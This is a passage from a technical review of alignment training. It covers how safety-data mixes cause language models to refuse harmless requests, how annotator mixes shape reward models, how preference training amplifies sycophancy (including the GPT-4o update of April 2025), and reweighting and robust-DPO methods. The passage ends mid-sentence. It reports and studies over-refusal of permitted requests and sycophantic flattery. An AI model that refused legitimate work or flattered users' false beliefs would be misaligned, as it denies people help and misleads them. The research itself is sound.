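*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of such cues. In the study, GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each harmful training prompt, so that a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 previously trained not to refuse turned down 4% of these harmless prompts. After training on refusals alone, it turned down all of them. When training also included harmless examples, with a weight of 0.8 in the loss, it still turned down 71% of the prompts, and 45% when they were rewritten to be much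 less similar to the originals.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes the spillover to similarity in how the model represents prompts. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it represents similarly, whether or not they are harmful.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits safety responses into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in the XSTest benchmark after training on explanations alone, and 39% after training on both parts. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation lowered the figure from 71% to 44%, although the phrase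 has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for the model to associate a style of response with a few words in the prompt.

Refusal examples are not the only cause of false refusals, however. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) found that false refusals also increased as models became safer under a method whose training data contained no refusals. The paper concludes that refusal examples don't cause the problem, but its result shows only that the problem can arise without them.

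### Varying the share of safety data

Meta's scaling study for Llama 2 was an early test of the mixture of helpfulness and safety data. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up between 0% and 10% of the total. The paper places this study in the RLHF stage but describes supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model, so the study doesn't show how the mixture affects reinforcement learning.

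The average safety score rose with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. False refusals increased on both ordinary and borderline prompts, reaching 0.05% of ordinary prompts for the model trained on all the safety data. A change that affects one ordinary prompt in 2,000 can easily go unnoticed in an average helpfulness score. The best share of safety data also depends on the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share than its 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe.

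Later experiments used higher shares of safety data and found larger side effects. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples with about 260,000 general ones and trained with DPO. For Llama-3-8B, tripling the safety data raised the share of safe responses to difficult real-world prompts from 71% to 78%, but lowered average benchmark accuracy from 67% to 60%. The drop in accuracy may reflect both false refusals and lost ability, because the benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer.

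Kim and Kim measured false refusals directly. They combined 1,024 general examples with between 256 and 2,048 safety examples, so the safety share ranged from 20% to 67%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and harmless ones from XSTest:

| Safety examples | Stock refusals: harmful answered (%) | Stock refusals: harmless answered (%) | Explanations: harmful answered (%) | Explanations: harmless answered (%) |
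|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 48 | 2 | 71 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 24 | 3 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 70 |

Adding safety data with stock refusals made the model much less useful but hardly any safer, because it already refused nearly all harmful requests at the start. Explanations prevented the loss of usefulness in this model, but worked less well in the other three. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 11 points with either kind of response, although it was always much higher with explanations.

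The problem is smaller in a finished product than in these small training runs on base models. For example, Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the same harmless prompts and 7% of the harmful ones.

Raising the share of safety data can even make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on tasks such as mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without safety data, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 20% of harmful prompts on average. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered this to 7.5%, while random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59%, probably because BeaverTails contains noisy examples. Choosing BeaverTails examples whose refusals differed most from the model's own answers brought the rate down to 14%. In a separate test that varied the share of safety data, safer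 models generally refused more harmless prompts, but more BeaverTails data made models less safe.

All of these studies changed the training data but kept the test sets the same. Most report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, so readers can still calculate the results for a different share of harmful prompts, provided the prompts within each group resemble those in use. Most of the studies also increased the amount of safety data along with its share, so their results don't separate the effects of amount and share.

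### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add training examples of harmless requests that look harmful. In a well-controlled test of this, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on difficult jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and then repeated the training with a harmless lookalike after each jailbreak. Both runs used the same harmful examples in the same order.

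| Training | Jailbreaks answered harmfully (%) | Harmless lookalikes refused (%) | Plain harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |

Adding harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks undid more than half of the increase in refusals of plain requests, but harmful answers rose by three percentage points. Fine-tuning on plain harmless prompts alone left refusals of plain requests at 4.7%, so the harmful examples caused the increase. Gupta and colleagues didn't try mixing the jailbreaks with plain harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the resemblance and how much from the smaller share of harmful examples in the training data.

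Xue and colleagues come closer to answering that by comparing about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones made from the harmful training prompts. In their supervised runs, the model trained with the general examples refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that something went wrong with the baseline. Their reinforcement learning runs are more believable because neither model refused any mathematics problems. In those runs, replacing the general examples with the 248 matched ones reduced refusals on a difficult set of borderline prompts from 98% to 57%. But harmful answers rose from 8% to 25% on one benchmark and from 0.3% to 10% on another, a much larger increase than in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

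*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, where one asks for an explanation and the other for propaganda. Training on these pairs sharply reduced false refusals on new borderline prompts, while refusals of the targeted harmful prompts stayed high. Writing such pairs requires deciding exactly where the boundary lies, which is harder than collecting obviously harmful prompts.

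Developers can also change the objective. Meta kept a separate safety reward because its Love reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. OpenAI's safe-completions training is based on whether the response is harmful rather than whether the request should be refused. In controlled experiments, it made responses safer for illicit requests that could also have a legitimate purpose, and more helpful overall. The helpfulness score covers only safe responses, so it has to be read alongside the safety score. Misjudging a request does less damage under this approach because the user may still get a partial answer, but the approach relies on a judge that can recognize a harmful response.

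A separate filter has the advantage that its developer can adjust the threshold after training. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained such filters on synthetic harmful and harmless text. Including harmless text written to cover specified topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because it allowed better thresholds. Preliminary tests also suggested that adding topics an earlier filter had wrongly blocked reduced false positives.

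### When a training mix unlike real use is justified

Copying the real mix into the training data would be a mistake if answering a harmful request does more damage than refusing a harmless one. Let $K$ be the ratio of these two costs. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, refusing is the better choice when $pK > 1-p$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+K}$$

With a $K$ of 99, the model should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A training mix that is half harmful requests can produce this behavior. If 1% of real requests are harmful, moving to that mix multiplies every request's odds of being harmful by 99, so a model that refuses when harm is more likely than not in the training mix refuses in use when the chance exceeds 1%. A training mix with 10% harmful requests, like Llama 2's, would correspond to a $K$ of 11. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but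 it shows that a skewed mix can be a way to express how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

In the results from Gupta and colleagues, the best model depends on the real mix of requests and on $K$, the number of false refusals considered as bad as one harmful answer. In 10,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreaks and the rest are plainly harmless, training on jailbreaks and lookalikes prevents about 6 harmful answers and adds 970 false refusals, or roughly 150 for each harmful answer prevented. Training only on jailbreaks prevents 3 more harmful answers and adds another 1,750 false refusals, or nearly 600 for each. The original model is therefore best if $K$ is 100, the model trained on both is best if $K$ is 200, and the model trained only on jailbreaks is best if $K$ is 1,000. On a test set that was half harmful, the model trained only on jailbreaks would be best for any $K$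 above 6, so a developer who chose by that test could easily pick the wrong model for ordinary traffic. The original model also answered only 1.1% of plainly harmful requests, so if most real harmful requests are like that, the extra training prevents even fewer harmful answers.

A single $K$ for all harmful requests is hard to defend, because almost nobody would accept as many false refusals to prevent explicit fiction as to prevent instructions for a nerve agent, even though many policies prohibit both. A training mix that overrepresents harmful requests should therefore do so most for the worst harms, and can include minor ones at close to their rate in real use.

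Oversampling harmful requests also has a statistical justification, even if $K$ is 1. The Llama 2 paper calls safety a long-tail problem, in which a few very specific cases cause most of the difficulty. If 1% of 100,000 training requests are harmful, and one harmful request in 1,000 is of a particular dangerous kind, the training data contains about one example of that kind. Oversampling provides more examples, but the developer then has to keep the higher share of harmful requests from making the model too cautious. A filter's developer can correct its scores for the real base rate. A chatbot that generates its own refusals has no such score, so its developer has to adjust for the base rate during training, using either an estimated harmful share or the worst plausible one.

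## When the mix of annotators changes

Pairwise comparisons often cancel out a change in base rate, but not a change in the mix of annotators. Two people can rank the same responses in opposite orders, so when their shares of the data change, the response with the highest learned score can change too. This is conditional shift, and developers can't correct it by reweighting unless they recorded who gave each label.

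### How comparisons from different people combine

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that an annotator prefers the response to one of the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

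The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. The proof rests on a property of the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the predicted win probabilities of each response $a$ add up to its actual ones:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side grows with the score $r(a)$, so a response that wins more often on average must get a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

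Suppose a user asks a medical question, and the possible responses are a blunt answer (A), a careful answer (B) and a refusal (C). A share $q$ of annotators like directness and rank A over B over C. The rest are cautious and rank B over C over A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the average win rates are:

| Response | Average win rate | At $q$ = 75% | At $q$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | $q$ | 75% | 60% |
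| B (careful) | $1 - q/2$ | 62.5% | 70% |
| C (refusal) | $(1-q)/2$ | 12.5% | 20% |

A has the highest score only if $q$ exceeds $1 - q/2$, so the share must be above two thirds. A reward model trained with 75% direct annotators therefore favors A. If only 60% of users are direct, a reward model trained on all users' judgments would favor B, although 60% of users prefer A to B.

At 60%, the Bradley-Terry model fitted to these data gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of annotators would choose B. No set of three scores can reproduce both A's narrow wins over B and C and B's unanimous win over C, so the fit is a compromise. Optimization then exaggerates the fitted preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy trained at 75% produces A about 60 times as often as B, while the one trained at 60% produces B about 20 times as often as A.

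B is a reasonable compromise when 60% of annotators are direct, because the cautious annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But a majority vote would choose A, and most developers probably don't realize they have chosen differently. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the direct annotators in this population pretended to prefer a refusal to a careful answer, B's average win rate would drop to 40% and A would win.

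Comparisons also ignore how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant adds 10 points to a low-income student's rating of an answer and takes 1 point off everyone else's. If the developer averaged these ratings, the answer that mentions the grant would win once low-income students made up more than 9% of annotators. In a pairwise comparison, it would win only if they made up more than 50%. A few people with extreme ratings can outweigh everyone else in an average, but comparisons alone don't contain enough information to recover the average in general.

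### The choice of responses to compare

The threshold of two thirds in the medical example depends on the refusal being in the comparison. Without it, A beats B as soon as more than half of annotators prefer A. The same argument extends to responses that a policy writes at different rates. If a share $c$ of the compared responses are refusals, and the rest are half blunt and half careful, A needs a share of direct annotators above

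$$\frac{1+c}{2}$$

With 60% direct annotators, B wins if a third of the responses are refusals. If the policy improves until only a tenth are refusals, the threshold falls to 55% and A wins, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

Replacing the refusal with a sloppier blunt answer favors A instead. Direct annotators rank the new answer between A and B, and cautious annotators rank it last, so A now wins whenever direct annotators make up more than one third of the pool. A developer who sees the favored answer change between two rounds of data collection therefore can't conclude that the annotators changed, even if the sample of prompts stayed the same.

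A more basic problem is that annotators can't express a preference for a response they are never shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People within every country differed widely on whether they favored traditional or secular values, and on whether they emphasized security or self-expression. The 21 language models tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer.

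To isolate the effect of the responses, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the choices of a fixed GPT-4o judge, which always preferred responses expressing one chosen value, such as tradition. When the responses were written independently, even by 21 different models, the trained models beat the original at expressing that value only about as often as chance. When they instead asked one model to write four answers together, representing diverse values, win rates for the fine-tuning methods rose to around 70–90%. The same judge scored the results, so these figures measure whether the models learned its preferences, not whether people would like their answers. Still, recruiting more traditional annotators would achieve little if all the answers they compare are secular.

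### Testing on another population's judgments

A change in annotators' instructions alone can make a reward model useless for the new judgments. In some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison and on both together. They tested each model on held-out helpfulness judgments and on pairs of one safe and one jailbroken response, in which a model had answered a harmful request.

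| Training data | Helpfulness choices predicted (%) | Jailbroken response scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness | 49.5 | 3.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 25.1 |

The model trained on harmlessness did no better than chance at predicting which response people would find more helpful. Some of this may come from differences between the conversations in the two datasets rather than from the instructions. The combined model predicted helpfulness almost as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but its mixed standard made it much worse than the harmlessness model at rejecting jailbroken responses.

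Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A low figure can therefore be a sign that annotators are applying different standards, even if nobody recorded those standards. In another version, ranking responses by the low end of each range reduced how often the jailbroken response scored higher, from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

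*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on populations in different countries. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate language models' answers, often on controversial subjects. A general reward model predicted 58.6% of the choices made by people in seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. After further training on data from other people in the same country, the average rose to 62.1%. Accuracy rose by nine points in Mexico and hardly at all in Australia, and it fell by two points in South Africa.

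Part of this gain may be unrelated to nationality, because the general model had not been trained on PRISM conversations from any country. Training on one country's PRISM data and testing on another's would separate the effect of nationality from the effect of training on PRISM. For now, the 3.6 points are a rough estimate of how much country-specific data improve a general reward model, not of how much performance drops when the country changes.

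Oh and colleagues also tried training only on the choices that disagreed with the general model, expecting these to show what is distinctive about each country. Accuracy dropped to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The general model was right 58.6% of the time, so it disagreed with about two in five choices, and many of those disagreements are probably ordinary noise. Discarding every agreement also teaches the model to reverse preferences that the countries share. Accuracy recovered to 62.7% when the researchers gave the strongest disagreements less weight. A developer who adapts a reward model to new annotators should therefore be careful about training only on the choices that disagree with the general model.

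Published averages can hide differences of this kind. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested reward models on a benchmark covering ten languages. The model with the best average scored 78.1 in German and 67.6 in Arabic. Harder questions in Arabic may explain some of the gap.

Differences between groups within a country seem to have a smaller effect on the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the same responses to prompts about gender. Men rated them as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. Ali and colleagues then trained separate models with DPO on equal amounts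 of data from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points, and training on liberal or White participants' ratings raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points.

The differences may be small partly because people within each group disagreed a lot. The experiment shows that the source of the ratings changes a model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether men would be dissatisfied with the model trained on women's ratings, because GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs.

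The effect of a change in annotators also depends on how the developer combines disagreeing ratings. If the share of annotators who call a response toxic falls from 55% to 45%, a majority vote reverses the label, while the average rating changes only slightly. In the same study, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 23 for average ratings and 16 for majority votes. Since averaging and majority voting both leave one label per response, this suggests that the information lost in a majority vote matters more than the smaller number of labels.

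Even replacing all the annotators may move a model only part of the way to a new population. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained a separate model for each of five countries and compared its values with that country's answers to a survey not used in training. The average error fell by between 16% and 28%. People in India and Japan chose their country's model over the original just over 70% of the time when asked which response was more typical of their country's values. In Brazil, the figure was 58%, which could be chance. These comparisons used prompts on which the two models differed most, so the improvement would be less visible in ordinary use.

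In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the models trained with DPO for each country differed much less than the countries do, and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses kept 30%, so the data contained differences that DPO didn't capture. People judged only the model made for their own country, so the study doesn't show how people in Japan would judge the Indian model.

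### When the same annotators judge differently

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for cases in which stress or repeated exposure to disturbing material changes what annotators prefer. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from annotators affected in this way, and the effect raises their chance of choosing a given response by $\delta$, the chance of that response being chosen in the combined data rises by $f\delta$.

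In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of labels come from strained annotators, who choose a response 15 percentage points more often. This moves the combined preference for that response from 50% to 53%, and the learned score difference from 0 to 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this small difference makes the optimal policy produce the favored response more than three times as often as the other one, if both started out equally likely.

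Hiring more annotators under the same conditions leaves this bias in place. It may not make the estimate much more precise either, because annotators who share a workplace and a schedule may change in the same direction. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within groups is 0.1, their labels contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Checking whether annotators agree with each other would also miss the problem, since colleagues in the same state may agree.

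The paper predicts that strained annotators favor responses that validate emotions immediately and unconditionally, and that models trained on their labels respond this way mainly when users are distressed. A developer could test for this shift in annotators' preferences by tracking them over a work session and after a run of disturbing prompts, while accounting for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis.

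Nobody has measured the size of this effect in a real system, so all the numbers above are illustrations. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from people ranking chatbot responses. The most direct test would be to check whether preferences change with cumulative exposure, but only developers and their contractors have the necessary records.

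### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on April 25. By April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

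The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user reward scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. The flattering answer gets the higher total if the user reward has more than a third of the weight. As with a Borda count, the favored response can change even when the people and standards behind each part stay the same, though here the size of each reward matters as well as the order.

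OpenAI's update is closer to a change in annotator mix than to label shift, because it gave users' verdicts more influence over the final reward. This explains how a useful signal can cause harm when a developer adds it to others that already work. OpenAI didn't describe the update as label shift, and its account doesn't suggest that the share of thumbs-up had changed.

The comparison doesn't explain why users' verdicts were a poor guide, and it is misleading in one respect. The new feedback came from ChatGPT users, the people the model was for, so a mismatch between annotators and users can't have been the whole problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may like a flattering answer at the time and still be worse off after months of them. The company's live tests had the same weakness. The small group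 of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. Its release process included no test for sycophancy.

The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated these changes. Memory alone is a plausible contributor. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training.

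### When biased labels make a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For a prompt that contains such a belief, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those responses, and $m_0$ the average over responses that correct the user. Under the optimal policy, the share that agree changes by

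$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average over all responses. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. It can't change much if the starting model almost always corrects the user, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

When training is weak ($\beta$ is large), the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong training can reverse the result, because the exponential gives the highest rewards most of the weight. Suppose half of the starting responses agree and the other half are corrections, each with a reward of 1. Of the agreeing responses, 95% have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are especially charming, have a reward of 4, for an average of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 10, the share of agreeing responses falls from 50% to 48%, but with $\beta$ at 1 it rises to 58%. A developer who tested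 only weak training would have seen agreement fall and concluded that the reward model was safe.

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward to the annotators by looking at pairs with one agreeing response and one correction. They take the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response and average them across these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, a positive average means that agreement gets a higher average reward than correction. The average can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose an agreeing response 60% of the time over each of nine mediocre corrections, but only 1% of the time over an excellent one. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so training reduces sycophancy.

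The direction can also depend on the mix of annotators. If some annotators choose the agreeing response in a pair 80% of the time and the others 30% of the time, the combined data favor agreement once the first group makes up more than 40% of the mix. A mixture of people usually doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as in the medical example. The theory then guarantees a reward for agreement only if the bias in the labels is larger than a bound based on the model's error.

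Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. When they then generated several ordinary responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and fell on the rest. The direction of these changes matched their account well, but the overall effect depends on how common each kind of prompt is in use.

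The paper's remedy is the smallest change to the optimal policy that keeps sycophancy from rising, which amounts to subtracting a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing responses. In the example with charming responses and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.30. Applying it requires reliably detecting agreement, and the paper doesn't test whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training.

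The evidence that annotators generally reward flattery is less clear than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets validated the user. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the more validating response and subtracted the share in which annotators preferred the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website compare models, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected from the same five countries as their survey. Much of the preference for validation came from cases in which the user was right.

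The datasets differed most where validation was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Switching datasets could reverse the training signal on the prompts where sycophancy does harm. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and the responses they compare, so the annotators may not account for all the variation between datasets.

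Shapira and colleagues suggest that some feedback might be worse because people who judge answers to their own questions may favor agreement with their mistaken beliefs, which an independent annotator may not share. This would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, but it remains a conjecture. The comparison of datasets doesn't settle it, since annotators for Community Alignment also wrote many of their own prompts and still showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

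## Training for a known or unknown change of mix

A developer who expects the mix to change after training, and has a sample of the new mix, can reweight old feedback to resemble it. Without a sample, the developer can train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst mix within a set distance of the training data. The main methods of both kinds use pairwise feedback, so they deal with changes in tasks, responses and annotators rather than in the share of approvals.

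### Reweighting old comparisons

Like BCO's weights for complaints, the weights in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* are ratios of two probabilities, but they correct for the drift from the starting policy $\pi_1$ to the current policy $\pi_i$. When Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model on the old pairs, they multiply each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by

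$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

A pair that the current policy would generate twice as often gets double the weight. The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$, but both cancel if the prompts and the judges' standards stay the same. This weighting corrects for covariate shift without new responses or labels.

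The weights affect which responses an imperfect reward model scores wrongly. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, a model trained without them approaches the best fit for the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for the current policy's.

The weights can become extreme because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 2% more likely, the whole response becomes 52 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 2,750. A few pairs like this would dominate the loss. In the paper's error bound, the error grows in proportion to the largest weight but shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 10 can therefore require 100 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

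Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variance in two ways. They compare the current policy with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current responses, which caps every weight at 10, and they raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which lowers the cap to 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. The correction is therefore very mild, and most pairs count almost as much as before.

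The method still did well. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference responses, scored by a larger reward model instead of human judges. The reinforcement learning baseline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, for every model except the largest, which uses a related algorithm. The corrected version trains in three rounds.

| Task and model | DPO (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | With corrected reward model (%) |
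|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

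The paper's experiments are good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for importance weighting, because much of the gain comes from a second change. After each round, the method measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one, which lets the policy move further. In a single run with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Retraining the reward model may explain part of the rest, since neither of the paper's two ablations retrained it without weights. Stronger weights also didn't clearly help. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no trend.

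With this method, the developer can also calculate both probabilities in the ratio exactly, which few developers could do for other changes of mix. But the method needs the starting policy's probability for every training response, which rules out preference data from unknown models. For a new mix of prompts, the developer has to estimate the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly, and tries to do without both assumptions. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes a more practical approach and weights preference data from mixed sources to suit a chosen target dataset.

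Weighting whole tasks is much easier than weighting individual responses. If coding makes up 10% of the old comparisons and 50% of the new requests, each coding comparison gets a weight of 5 and each of the others gets 0.56. With these weights, 10,000 old comparisons estimate an average loss about as precisely as 3,600 comparisons from the new mix would. That reduction is tolerable, but weights can't help with a task that the old data don't contain.

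Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning*, use unlabeled responses from the current policy instead of weights. Their method alternates between preserving the original preferences and training the reward model to distinguish more sharply between the new responses. They report better alignment over repeated rounds. But because the new responses are unlabeled, nothing in the training objective ensures that the sharper distinctions are correct.

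### Training for the worst mix

When the new mix is unknown, distributionally robust optimization replaces the average loss with the worst average loss over a set of distributions. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this to DPO:

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{P:\,D(P,\,P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta)\big]$$

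Here $z$ is a prompt with two responses and a label, $P_0$ is the training distribution, $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed.

Suppose 80% of the training pairs concern writing and have an average loss of 0.2, while 20% concern coding and have an average loss of 0.9. Ordinary DPO minimizes the overall average, which is currently 0.34. If up to 20% of the data may change, the worst mix is 60% writing and 40% coding, with an average loss of 0.48. Robust training gives coding this 40% weight and recalculates the worst mix as the losses change.

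The difficulty is that developers have samples only from $P_0$. Xu and colleagues offer two approximations. The first, KLDPO, measures distance by KL divergence. At each step it calculates the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of every pair, gives the pair a weight proportional to

$$\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$$

and updates the policy on the weighted loss. The temperature $\tau$ takes the place of the radius, and a lower temperature allows a larger shift. In the example, coding's share of the weight rises from 20% to 50% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 99.6% at 0.1. Xu and colleagues used temperatures as low as 0.005, at which a loss of 0.70 gets seven times the weight of a loss of 0.69. A pair can have a high loss because the policy handles that kind of request badly or because its label is wrong, and KLDPO raises the weight in both cases.

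The second approximation, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, the average cost of moving one distribution's examples until they match another's. This allows new examples near the old ones, while KLDPO can only reweight the examples it has. For small radii, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty:

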